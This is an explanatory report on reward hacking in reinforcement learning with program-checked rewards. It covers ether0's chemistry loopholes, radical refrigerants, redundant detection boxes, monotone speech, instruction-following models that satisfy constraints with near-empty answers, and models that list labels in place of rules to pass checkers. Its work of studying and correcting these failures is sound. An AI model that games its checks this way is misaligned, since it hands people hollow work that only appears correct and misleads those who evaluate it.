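A membership test also ignores how often a fragment occurs, so a group found in one known molecule counts as much as a group found in a million. With the filter in place, ether0 overused nitro groups (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms attached), especially when it had to complete a partial molecule. Nitro groups are common in chemistry, and some medicines contain them, but drug designers prefer to avoid them. As with the daily schedules, the problem was in the outputs as a whole, even though each one could pass the check.

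Narayanan and colleagues listed six features they wanted to see less often: nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines, charged amines, multiple thiol bonds, and saturated chains of seven or more carbon atoms. Peroxides and hydrazines are on this list even though the researchers had introduced the filter partly because of them. This is probably because real molecules contain them too. The malaria drug artemisinin, for instance, is a peroxide.

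The researchers used the list at two points in training. They first trained seven specialist models on separate tasks, then combined them by *distillation*, which here means fine-tuning one general model on the specialists' correct answers. For four groups of tasks, they removed answers with any of the six features from this data. They could not filter the data for molecule completion, the task in which they had noticed the nitro groups, because too few answers would have remained.

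The second measure was a 1-point bonus given only to answers that were correct and had none of the six features. It applied during the last 50 of the general model's 434 reinforcement learning steps. The bonus was meant to discourage the features without marking answers wrong for having them. Under GRPO, its effect depends on the other rollouts in the group, which had four members in this phase.

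| Answers in the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two wrong, one correct with a nitro group, one correct and clean | 0, 0, 1, 2 | −0.90, −0.90, +0.30, +1.51 |
| Three correct with nitro groups, one correct and clean | 1, 1, 1, 2 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| Four correct with nitro groups | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first group, training still makes the correct answer with a nitro group more likely. In the second, it makes such answers less likely, although they are all correct. Without the bonus, every answer in this group would have received the same reward, giving no training signal. In the third group, the bonus has no effect because the policy did not produce a clean answer to reward. The paper's account of the bonus does not include how often the six features appeared before and after it was added, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

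### Repairs to the reasoning text

The reward checked only the tags around ether0's reasoning, and the reasoning deteriorated as accuracy rose. It came to include made-up chemical names, stray brackets, digressions and foreign scripts. One invented word, "reductamol", first appeared around step 50, and the model used it often for the rest of that run. Narayanan and colleagues wrote in their announcement that the reasoning became more alien as training continued, and that chemists disagreed about whether it was useful.

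Narayanan and colleagues asked a language model to grade the specialists' reasoning and filtered out the bad examples before distillation. This removed the Arabic characters, but in the next stage, the model being trained began to use Cyrillic ones. The researchers then added a text-pattern search for 28 character sets. Greek is not among them, presumably because chemists use Greek letters in compound names.

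Both filters changed the fine-tuning examples but not the reward. The general model therefore began reinforcement learning after training on cleaner text, but nothing in the reward kept its output clean. Even so, removing badly reasoned examples raised test accuracy by a few percentage points, and human reviewers preferred the resulting reasoning.

### Ingredients that a laboratory can buy

In ether0's retrosynthesis task, the model receives a target molecule and proposes a reaction to make it. The prompts specified a commercially feasible, single-step route, according to *links for july*, a blog post by Mukherjee that discusses White's essay on these rewards. White (2025) announced the essay as covering "all the ridiculous ways we had to avoid reward hacking".

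The Latent Space show notes describe two of the model's tricks. One was to add nitrogen gas, which laboratories can buy but which takes no part in the reaction. This would satisfy a rule that requires at least one ingredient, but not all of them, to be purchasable. The other was to use acid–base chemistry to move a single atom. If the starting material differs from the target by only one hydrogen atom, the reaction is easy and gives the right product, but someone still has to make the starting material.

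White closed these loopholes with a final rule that requires every reactant to be in a large catalog of purchasable compounds, stored in another Bloom filter. Nitrogen gas still passes, but it no longer helps, because the other reactants must pass too. A near-copy of the target fails unless a supplier sells it.

The program must also check whether the reaction gives the target. Narayanan and colleagues used Molecular Transformer for this, a neural network that predicts reaction products, so this reward is also only partly rule-based. The published version of that network was right 64.1% of the time on ether0's test set for predicting reaction products. It is probably more accurate on the retrosynthesis problems, because the researchers generated the targets by applying well-known types of reaction to purchasable fragments. But its predictions can still be wrong, no laboratory confirms them,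 and the reward does not cover temperature, solvent or purification.

Mukherjee found it remarkable that such a simple reward led the model to propose sensible reactions. The model found loopholes while the rule was loose, but it learned a usable version of the task under a stricter rule.

### Refrigerants with unpaired electrons

A smaller project had a similar problem with a weaker validity rule. Goldszal, Calanzone and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery of Sustainable Refrigerants through Physics-Informed RL Fine-Tuning of Sequence Models*, trained Llama 3.2 1B to propose new refrigerants, first by fine-tuning it on about 37 million known molecules and then with GRPO. A valid molecule earned one point plus a weighted score for its predicted properties, and an invalid molecule earned zero.

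| Property | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cooling efficiency and capacity | 40% |
| Critical temperature, above which the substance cannot condense | 40% |
| Size of the molecule | 10% |
| Global warming potential | 5% |
| Flammability | 5% |

At first, a molecule counted as valid if the chemistry software RDKit could read its SMILES string. As the policy moved away from the fine-tuning data, it began to produce *radicals*, molecules in which an atom has an unpaired electron because a bond is missing. Their predicted properties were good, but radicals are too unstable to use as refrigerants.

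The notation makes radicals easy to write. The software normally fills in missing hydrogen atoms, so it reads `CC` as ethane, with three hydrogen atoms on each carbon. But it adds none to atoms in square brackets, so the second carbon in `C[CH2]` has one bond too few, and the software accepts the string as a valid radical. Goldszal and colleagues found the problem when they analyzed the model's outputs, and then changed the rule to count any radical as invalid.

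Two features of the training probably encouraged the drift. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero, so the objective did not pull the policy back toward ordinary molecules. The property scores also relied on neural networks trained on measurements of only 1,010 molecules for flammability and 937 for the rate of one atmospheric reaction. Those datasets probably contained few radicals, which would make predictions for radicals unreliable.

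The reward had no separate term for stability, and banning radicals did not make up for that. Some of the final candidates contain highly strained three-atom rings, which chemists know to be unstable. One candidate the researchers present, `C(F)N(F)N(F)F`, meets their limits for efficiency, temperature, flammability and warming potential. It also has two nitrogen atoms bonded to each other, as in the hydrazines that the ether0 team tried to avoid. The two projects have different uses in mind, but a chemist would probably question this molecule's stability before considering its cooling efficiency.

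Ether0's filter would help little with molecules this small. In the candidate above, every atom lies within two bonds of the first nitrogen, so one of its fragments is the whole molecule. A filter of known fragments would accept the molecule only if someone had already made it, which defeats the purpose of searching for new refrigerants.

Goldszal and colleagues added another rule because early runs kept producing the same few molecules. It multiplies the reward by a factor that falls each time a molecule reappears:

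```
factor = e^( −0.5 (c − 1) )
```

Here *c* is the number of times the molecule has appeared in recent batches. The factor is 1 the first time, 0.61 the second and 0.14 the fifth, and molecules similar to earlier ones also lose some reward. Unlike most of the rules in these reports, this one compares an output with earlier outputs. The rule stabilized training, but variety remained limited. Of 65,536 generated molecules, 786 were distinct and met the researchers' criteria. Generating 1,024,000 molecules, almost 16 times as many, yielded only 894.

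### When every output is valid

Some developers avoid invalid molecules by choosing a notation that cannot express them. *MolReasoner* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used SELFIES, in which every string stands for a chemically valid molecule, so all rollouts pass a validity check from the start.

Their model had to design a molecule from a written description, and it regularly produced valid molecules with the wrong parts. The researchers responded with two additional comparisons to the molecule described, which count for half of its structural score:

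```
fragment score = 0.5 · (shared fragments / all fragments in either molecule)
               + 0.5 · (shared fragments / fragments in the reference)

group score    = exp( −(differences in group counts) / (groups in the reference) )
```

If the reference has four fragments and the model's answer contains three of them plus one wrong one, the fragment score is 0.5 × 3/5 + 0.5 × 3/4, or 0.675. If the reference has two functional groups and the answer is missing one, the group score is about 0.61. Zhao and colleagues report that experiments removing parts of their method suggest the combined reward helps against reward hacking. The approach suits this task better than it would suit ether0's formula task, because each description refers to one particular molecule.

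Sometimes even an expert cannot tell whether a model has exploited its reward. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for preprint reviews, discusses models trained to improve a computed score for how strongly a molecule binds to its target. The trained models removed negatively charged groups, and the score improved by 26.1 kilocalories per mole on average. The reviewer notes that the improvement could reflect real chemistry or an artifact of the scoring formula. The study had no second measure of binding or laboratory test to settle the question.

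### Redundant boxes and flat speech

Similar problems arise outside chemistry. *VLM-R1* (2025), which applied DeepSeek's approach to models that take images as input, reported reward hacking in object detection, where the model must draw a box around every object of a given type. A program can compare these boxes with those that human annotators drew, but under the original reward the model learned to draw many redundant boxes.

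The standard score for detection, average precision, shows how this can pay. The program goes through the boxes in order of confidence. Each time a box matches another real object, it records the precision, which is the share of correct boxes up to that point. It then adds up these values and divides by the number of real objects. Suppose an image shows two dogs:

| Boxes drawn | Average precision |
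|---|---|
| One, which is correct | (1/1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Five, of which the first and fifth are correct | (1/1 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.7 |
| The same five, followed by 20 wrong ones | (1/1 + 2/5) / 2 = 0.7 |

A correct guess raises the score, and wrong boxes at the end of the list don't lower it. A person looking at the third image would see 23 boxes with no dog in them. In response, *VLM-R1* added a rule that lowers the reward when the model draws more boxes than the annotators did. This rule relies on complete annotations, because it also penalizes a correct box around an object the annotators missed.

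*No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025) reports a gap in speech synthesis that is harder to close with a rule. Prosody is the rhythm, stress and intonation of speech. A common way to score synthetic speech is to have a speech recognizer transcribe it and to count the differences from the intended text:

```
character error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the text
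```

Training on rewards based on a speech recognizer's transcript made the speech monotonous. "You're coming tomorrow" can be a statement or a question, depending on the intonation, but the words in the transcript are the same. A lively reading and a flat one therefore earn the same reward if the recognizer transcribes both correctly. If the recognizer makes slightly fewer mistakes with flat speech, GRPO can push the model toward it. To restore natural intonation, the researchers trained the model on people's choices between recordings.

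### More rules or human judgment

The table compares what the programs could test with what they missed, and lists the developers' responses.

| Task | What the program could test | What it missed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules (ether0) | atom counts and valence | whether a chemist could or would make the molecule | filter of known fragments, list of unwanted groups |
| Planning a reaction (ether0) | purchasable ingredients, predicted product | whether the ingredients did any real work | catalog check on every ingredient |
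| Designing refrigerants | readable notation, predicted properties | stability | ban on radicals |
| Detecting objects | overlap with annotated boxes | whether each box was needed | penalty for extra boxes |
| Synthesizing speech | the words | intonation | human preferences |

Only the speech researchers brought human preferences back into training. The other teams could describe the fault in terms a program can compute, such as an unpaired electron or a surplus box. Flat speech has no feature that a program can check as directly. A program could reward variation in pitch, but then random variation would score as well as natural intonation.

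New rules worked best when they drew on a large body of existing knowledge. Ether0's fragment filter and its catalog of compounds each covered thousands of cases that nobody had to foresee. The bans on radicals and unwanted groups covered only faults that someone had already seen in the outputs, and the strained refrigerants show that a related fault can remain. Finding each fault also took an expert, because a programmer without training in chemistry could have read the refrigerant model's outputs and noticed nothing wrong with the square brackets.

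FutureHouse also tried training on people's ratings of scientific hypotheses, but according to Latent Space this did not work. The raters responded to tone, specific facts and how easily someone could act on a hypothesis, and paid too little attention to how much it would matter if it were true. FutureHouse switched to a less direct signal, which was the discoveries that users clicked on or downloaded.

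## Matched training runs in instruction following

Most reports of exploited rewards lack matched training runs, but research on instruction following has them. In this research, a user adds a requirement, such as a word limit or a required keyword, to an ordinary request. A program can check whether the response meets the requirement but not whether it answers the request. Researchers have trained the same model with a reward for meeting the requirements alone and with a reward that also covers the answer.

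### Three collections of constraints

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts with constraints from 25 templates, such as a minimum length or a number of times a keyword must appear. A short Python function tests each constraint. By 2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues argued that models had overfitted to the 25 templates, and released IFBench for testing and IFTrain for training. IFBench has 300 prompts with 58 new constraints, such as including exactly five numbers or ending every sentence with an emoji. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1, scored below 50% on it. IFTrain adds 29 constraints.

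Except for constraints on copying, these tests don't compare the response with the request. A response about the wrong topic passes if it has the right number of words. Three of IFTrain's constraints tell the model to copy text instead of answering or following it, so ignoring the request is correct in those cases.

Some constraints also make the request harder to answer well. One constraint in IFBench requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, which the best one-sentence summary of an article would rarely do. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy the request or the constraint but not both.

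### Early signs of empty answers

*Tulu 3* reports that models exploited the checks when trained on prompts with IFEval's constraints. The weight β of the KL penalty ranged from 0.1 to 0.01 across runs. At 0.01, the paper reports, the model no longer produced meaningful content. Even at 0.1, one response to a request to measure a pen in five paragraphs contained only the words "Paragraph 1" to "Paragraph 5" and some dividers. Other responses at that weight were sensible, including one that gave the length of a typical pen as 14 to 15.5 centimeters.

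The released eight-billion-parameter model avoided serious damage but gained little, with its IFEval score rising from 81.1 to 82.4. Some other runs reached 84.8 but tended to do worse on other tests.

Pyatkin and colleagues started from an earlier checkpoint of the same model and trained it only on constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 and its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge changed by about two points or less. GPT-4.1 also rated how well responses answered the request with the constraint removed, and it gave the original model higher scores.

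One example shows how far the answers could drift. The request was a word problem about how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The constraints required at least 972 words, four keywords, at least five uses of "interview" and six highlighted sections. The response kept repeating the keywords and "interview" in bold.

Pyatkin and colleagues then added a learned reward model. A response that satisfied constraints gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost 0.5 otherwise. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score rose only to 30, a gain less than a quarter as large as the earlier one. This run was shorter, at 1,100 steps, which may account for part of the difference.

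In *IFDecorator*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) sorted such responses into four types. Some copy a placeholder, such as answering "<<title>>" when the user wants a blog title inside double angle brackets. Others fill a list with dummy entries, repeat a letter or word to reach a count, or copy section markers without adding content. The researchers wrote trap prompts that invite these shortcuts and kept the prompts out of training. Adding a language model's judgment of whether a response met the user's intent cut the share of exploited traps from 14.53% to 7.60%.

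### A reward that includes content

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, October 2026) compared training on IFTrain with training on a new dataset, LIFT-Train. Each LIFT-Train task is to write a document on a given topic, usually with an outline. In one example, about the ice hockey world championships, the history section must describe the first official tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. Code counts the uses of "tournament" and checks the language. A language model, Gemma-4-31B, judges the content of each section separately.

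For tasks with an outline, the reward is

```
reward = 0.1 · (share of outline constraints satisfied)
       + 0.9 · (share of all other constraints satisfied)
```

Goldstein and colleagues' formula gives more credit than they say to a response that satisfies the formatting constraints without providing real content. They write that such a response earns almost nothing, but the 90% covers word counts and languages as well as content, and the sampling rules allow at least as many code-checked constraints per section as judged ones. If a section has two of each, text that satisfies only the code-checked pair earns half of that section's credit. A response that also covers the content earns more, so GRPO favors it over the empty one.

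The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B before training and after 180 steps of GRPO on each dataset.

| Benchmark | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.712 | 0.764 | 0.723 |
| IFBench | 0.270 | 0.430 | 0.278 |
| LIFT-Bench | 0.423 | 0.451 | 0.822 |
| AdvancedIF | 0.392 | 0.374 | 0.401 |
| ComplexBench | 0.324 | 0.316 | 0.327 |

Training on each dataset mainly improved scores on the benchmark designed to go with it. AdvancedIF and ComplexBench are fairer tests because neither dataset was modeled on them and both use criteria that cover content. Scores on both fell with IFTrain and rose with LIFT-Train, but no change exceeded two points. IFTrain's 1.8-point drop on AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 prompts, could be due to chance.

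Answer lengths are much stronger evidence. On held-out prompts, the median answer of the model trained on IFTrain shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the reward had reached its maximum of 1, and to 18 by step 390. At that point, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8. The model trained on LIFT-Train wrote median answers of 389 to 533.5 words throughout. The gap between the two models is not very informative because LIFT-Train's prompts call for whole documents, but the choice of prompts does not easily explain the steady fall under IFTrain.

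Answers could be as short as a single word. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The complete response was "China", and it received the full reward of 1. A response that broke any constraint would have received 1/256. A real chapter would almost certainly use "the" more than four times, so each additional sentence increased the risk of failure and could not increase the reward. The flower shop problem instead set a minimum length, and the easiest way to pass was to repeat words. Reward hacking can therefore make answers longer or shorter, depending on the constraint.

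Answers kept getting shorter after the reward had leveled off at its maximum, possibly because longer answers failed more often in the few groups that still had mixed results.

The two datasets differ in more than their rewards, so Goldstein and colleagues also trained on a version of LIFT-Train without outlines. Its prompts apply each constraint to the whole response, as IFTrain's do, but the reward still covers content. Answers did not collapse in this run either, so the outlines are unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers acknowledge a remaining confound: LIFT-Train's topics come from Wikipedia, while IFTrain's prompts come from users' conversations. The constraints also differ. For instance, LIFT-Train's released data has no general limit on repeating words, which gives a model less reason to write one-word answers.

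The judge is also less reliable than its agreement score of 0.73 might suggest. That score is a macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for accepting and rejecting responses. Gemma accepted 221 of the 227 responses that human annotators accepted, but also 45 of the 78 that they rejected. The score was lower, at 0.54, when the judge saw the whole document instead of the relevant section. A judge this lenient can still penalize "China" as a chapter of history, but a policy could probably get weak content past it. Because the same judge scores LIFT-Bench, some of the rise to 0.822 may come from the policy getting better at satisfying the judge rather than at writing documents.

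*VerIF* (2025) isolated the effect of a language-model judge more directly by removing it from a reward that also includes code checks. Without the judge, the score on CFBench, which uses checklists, fell from 72.0 to 59.0. The IFEval score also fell, from 84.5 to 74.7, even though code alone decides that benchmark. Judging content therefore does not have to weaken performance on constraints that code can check.

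### The same prompts under two rewards

The confounds in *LIFT* largely disappear if both runs use the same prompts and constraints. Yoon, Seo and colleagues made this comparison in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (also October 2026), using 95,373 prompts, each with one to five constraints from IFEval or IFTrain. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and an 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3. In each of these five settings, one run used only the program's verdict, and the other used the researchers' method, CALIF, which adds a term for how likely a response would be without the constraint.

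They evaluated the models on IFBench with two scores. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of prompts whose response passes the program's checks. For response quality, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answers the request on a scale from 1 to 10, without considering the constraint. The table gives averages over the five settings.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
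|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checker only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training on the checker alone lowered quality in every setting. Quality fell most on prompts with constraints on individual words, which had been hardest for the original models. On these prompts, constraint satisfaction also rose the most, and answers became much shorter.

A fall in this quality score is sometimes appropriate, because at least two of IFBench's 58 constraints tell the model not to answer the request, and a model that obeys them deserves a low rating for its answer. Looking at prompts on which both the original and the trained model satisfied the constraint helps test whether obedience explains the decline. Quality still fell by 1.26 points on average on those prompts, and by 2.05 points on prompts that only the trained model passed. CALIF's corresponding changes were a gain of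 0.01 and a loss of 0.28.

In one example, a user asked what a piece of Python code does, with the constraint that no word appear more than five times. The original model gave a short explanation that met the constraint and was rated 7 for quality. After checker-only training, the model's full response was "config", which was rated 1. The original response had already earned full points from the checker, so the shorter one gained nothing on this prompt. Short responses had probably earned more reward on other prompts, and the model gave one here too.

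The quality ratings come from a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a bias in its judgments could account for part of the decline. Such judges often favor longer answers, and checker-only training made answers shorter. However, GPT-5.6 Sol gave its lowest average rating in these experiments to a model whose answers had more than tripled in length, so length alone does not explain the ratings. A reader can also see without a judge that "config" explains nothing. The direction of the decline is therefore more certain than its exact size.

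### The missing term and the likelihood band

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what the checker leaves out. Let x be the request, c the constraints and y a response. Then

```
p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)
```

The denominator is the same for every response. After taking logarithms, the best response is therefore the one with the highest value of

```
log p(c | y, x)  +  log p(y | x)
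```

The first term is high when the response satisfies the constraints, and it is approximated by the checker's result. The second term is high when the response would be a likely reply to the same request without any constraints. The checker-only reward omits this second term. The response "China" scores perfectly on the first term but very badly on the second.

The KL penalty does little to make up for this omission, because its weight here is low (β = 0.001) and it compares the policy with the reference policy's responses to the full prompt, including the constraint.

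A model can compute the second term directly. CALIF runs each response through the reference policy, with only the request as the prompt, and averages the log-probabilities of the tokens:

```
ℓ = (1/|y|) · Σ log π_ref( y_t | x, earlier tokens )
```

In one example, the user asked for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The original model's explanation had an ℓ of −1.25, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 29%. The checker-only model wrote two sentences, and the second only said that every sentence ends with an emoji. Its response had an ℓ of −5.05, or 0.6% per token.

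The simplest correction would be to protect quality with a bonus that grows with ℓ. When Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, the policy exploited the bonus by writing long, repetitive answers, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Once a text has repeated a phrase a few times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so every further copy raises the average probability per token.

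CALIF instead gives a bonus within a band. Before training, the reference policy writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The researchers compute ℓ for both, again using only the request as the prompt. The first value, ℓ₀, is the lower limit and the second, ℓ₁, is the upper limit. For a rollout with checker reward `r_ver`, the total reward is

```
r_ver          if ℓ < ℓ₀
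r_ver + 0.1    if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁  and  r_ver > 0
0              if ℓ > ℓ₁
```

In the first case, the response fits the request less well than the original model's attempt, so it keeps credit for the constraints but gets no bonus. In the second, it fits about as well as a normal answer. In the third, it is more predictable than an unconstrained answer, which suggests repetition, so it gets zero. A response inside the band that satisfies no constraint also gets zero. If the two limits are in reverse order, there is no bonus and only the cutoff at ℓ₁ applies.

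Under GRPO, even a tiny bonus determines the advantages when every rollout in a group passes the checker. This may be why the method worked at every bonus the researchers tried, from 0.001 to 1. The bonus has less effect when some rollouts in the group fail. Suppose a group has two full answers that fail, an empty answer that passes and a full answer that passes. If their rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1.1, the empty answer gets an advantage of +0.90, almost as much as the +1.09 for the full answer that passes.

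The results for Qwen3-1.7B without a reasoning phase show what each limit contributes. Length is in tokens.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average ℓ | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Checker only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Bonus that grows with ℓ | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Band without lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
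| Band without upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| Full band | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, even an answer like "config" could earn the bonus, and the model wrote the shortest answers of all. Answers grew longer and quality fell when the upper limit was removed.

The upper limit is a rough test because it comes from a single sampled response. A second response from the reference policy to the same request would have a higher ℓ than the first about half the time, so the rule can give zero to natural answers. These false negatives seem to have done little harm, since removing the upper limit raised constraint satisfaction by less than two points. Estimating each limit from eight samples gave similar results.

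CALIF retained about 43% of the checker-only run's average gain in constraint satisfaction. Some of the lost gain came from responses that passed the checks but had little or no useful content, though the published scores don't show how much. A stronger KL penalty was a worse compromise. With the checker-only reward and β = 0.05, Qwen3-1.7B kept its original quality of 3.98, but its constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

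The researchers also replaced the band with a bonus for high scores from a language-model judge. They tried two judges on each of two models. Quality was higher than with CALIF in three of the four cases, and constraint satisfaction was lower in all four. The judges used the same grading prompt as the final evaluation, which favors the judge bonus in the quality comparison.

### Stronger models and wider tests

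Yoon and colleagues also tested the models on AdvancedIF, ComplexBench and FollowBench, three benchmarks that cover more than checkable constraints. Nine measures in five settings gave 45 comparisons with the original models. CALIF improved the score in 40 of them and checker-only training in 14. Six of the 14 came from Qwen3-4B with a reasoning phase, which had the highest AdvancedIF score before training. Checker-only training raised this model's score on the main AdvancedIF measure from 41.13 to 44.61. It improved none of the nine scores for Qwen3-1.7B without a reasoning phase, and that model's score for useful and factual answers fell from 51.09 to 40.93.

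This pattern suggests that a stronger model can learn something useful from constraints even when its answers on IFBench get worse. The models in these comparisons were all small, with at most eight billion parameters. The collapse reported in *LIFT* also occurred in a small model, although Goldstein and colleagues used 32-billion-parameter models in other runs.

A stronger model may have less to gain from empty answers because it can satisfy more constraints while answering properly. When full answers often pass, fewer groups contain an empty answer as the only success. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that a much larger open model scored 57.75% on IFBench after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning. The five original models in Yoon and colleagues' experiments averaged 26.98%, by the looser scoring rule. But harder constraints could bring the problem back, since the worst damage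 in those experiments came from the constraints that models found hardest.

### Signs in released models

Yoon and colleagues used IFBench to compare three pairs of released checkpoints from OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The earlier checkpoint in each pair had gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The later one had also gone through reinforcement learning on checkable constraints and other tasks. In each pair, the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but gave lower-quality answers, and its responses were less likely given the request alone.

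These pairs differ in the same direction as the controlled runs, but they cannot isolate the effect of the constraint reward. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), reinforcement learning for the instruction-following models mixed general chat, mathematics and code. The developers started from two DPO candidates, one with the best average scores and one that did better in an informal "vibe test". They chose the final checkpoint by average performance, response length and another vibe test. Any of these steps could have changed how the model handles constraints.

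Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern among frontier models. They had three language models rate the answers and averaged the scores. Every model compared this way answered well when given the request alone and did worse when a constraint was added. The models that satisfied the most constraints tended to lose the most quality. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a paragraph that uses only one vowel will rarely be a good explanation. The comparison also does not show what caused the differences, since the models vary in much more than their rewards.

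A response from DeepSeek V4 Pro is harder to excuse. The model scored 9.33 out of 10 on a request without a constraint. When the researchers added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The model could easily have met the constraint and still included an explanation. IFBench nevertheless counts the response as a success, and Artificial Analysis, a widely used site that ranks models, bases its instruction-following score solely on IFBench's constraint checks.

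## Experiments with flawed checkers

The researchers in the experiments below knew or chose the checker's flaw, and most also scored the outputs by a stricter standard. Their results seem to conflict. Some found that training still worked with a checker that was wrong a fifth of the time, while others found that a small flaw ruined the model.

### Lists of labels in place of rules

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the labels. Here is a small constructed example:

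```
train a has a red car       eastbound
train b has a blue car      westbound
train c has a red car       eastbound

rule:   eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), color(C, red).
list:   eastbound(a).  eastbound(c).
```

The rule means that a train T is eastbound if it has a red car C. The same rule can be written in many ways, so a checker usually runs the answer and tests whether it labels every train correctly, rather than comparing it with a recorded rule. The list also passes this test, although it gives no reason for the labels and could not classify a fourth train.

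Helff and colleagues exposed such lists by renaming the trains and cars throughout the puzzle, leaving the colors and other properties unchanged. If trains a, b and c become t1, t2 and t3, the rule still labels every train correctly, but the list fails because it uses names that no longer exist. An answer that passes before the renaming and fails afterward counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on closed models. However, it would miss an answer that identified each eastbound train by a full description of its cars, since the description would still be accurate after the renaming.

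The researchers ran the test on 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. Most shortcuts occurred in the two hardest tiers. In the table, a puzzle counts as solved only if the answer still holds after renaming.

| Model | Solved, medium | Solved, hard | Shortcuts, medium | Shortcuts, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 50% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 74% | 44% | 23 | 59 |
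| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 50% | 23% | 14 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 26% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 3% | 147 | 184 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2% | 3 | 7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 11% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

A checker that tested only the labels would have accepted about 77% of GPT-5 nano's answers to the hard puzzles and about 50% of GPT-5's. It would have ranked GPT-5 nano above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 nano solved 3% of the puzzles and GPT-5 solved half.

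Every shortcut came from a model that Helff and colleagues classed as trained with RLVR, and they attribute the shortcuts to that training. The comparison alone is weak evidence for this, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, produced 13. Some of GPT-5's answers phrased the list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars identified by name. The researchers think this may reflect pressure to conceal the exploit, but the puzzle asked for a rule, so the model may only have been following the required form.

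A training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the label check and the other with the renaming check. Under the label check, scores with and without renaming rose together until about step 250. The score without renaming then kept rising while the score with renaming leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. Under the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. Each check was used in only one run, but the runs differed only in the reward, and the gap was large.

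### Checkers that accept too much or too little

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares seven kinds of flaw, whereas Helff and colleagues compared one flaw with its repair. It uses a task where a program can score explanations exactly. An access policy allows or blocks a request from an AI agent based on ten features of the request, such as the tool and the user's role, and the model must name the features that led to the decision.

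There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can check them all. A set of features is *sufficient* if the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. It is *minimal* if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. The exact score combines precision, the share of named features that belong to some minimal sufficient set, with recall, the share of the best-matching set that the model named. It also deducts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

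Suppose three features determine a decision, and the model names those three and five others. Precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the F1 score is 0.55. A checker that tests only whether the named features are sufficient gives this answer the maximum score, and naming more features can never lower the score.

The researchers first fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model, which then scored 0.731 on policies it had not seen. They then trained it for 150 steps against each checker. The table shows each checker's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. Where the table lists two final scores for a checker, they come from two separate runs.

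| Checker | Flaw | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | ignores unnecessary features | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | ignores unnecessary features | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | looks only at "allow" or "block" | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | misreads each feature at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | same | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
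| Noise, 30% | same | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | confuses related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | lacks one rule | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | misreads some explanations | 0.090 | 0.865 |

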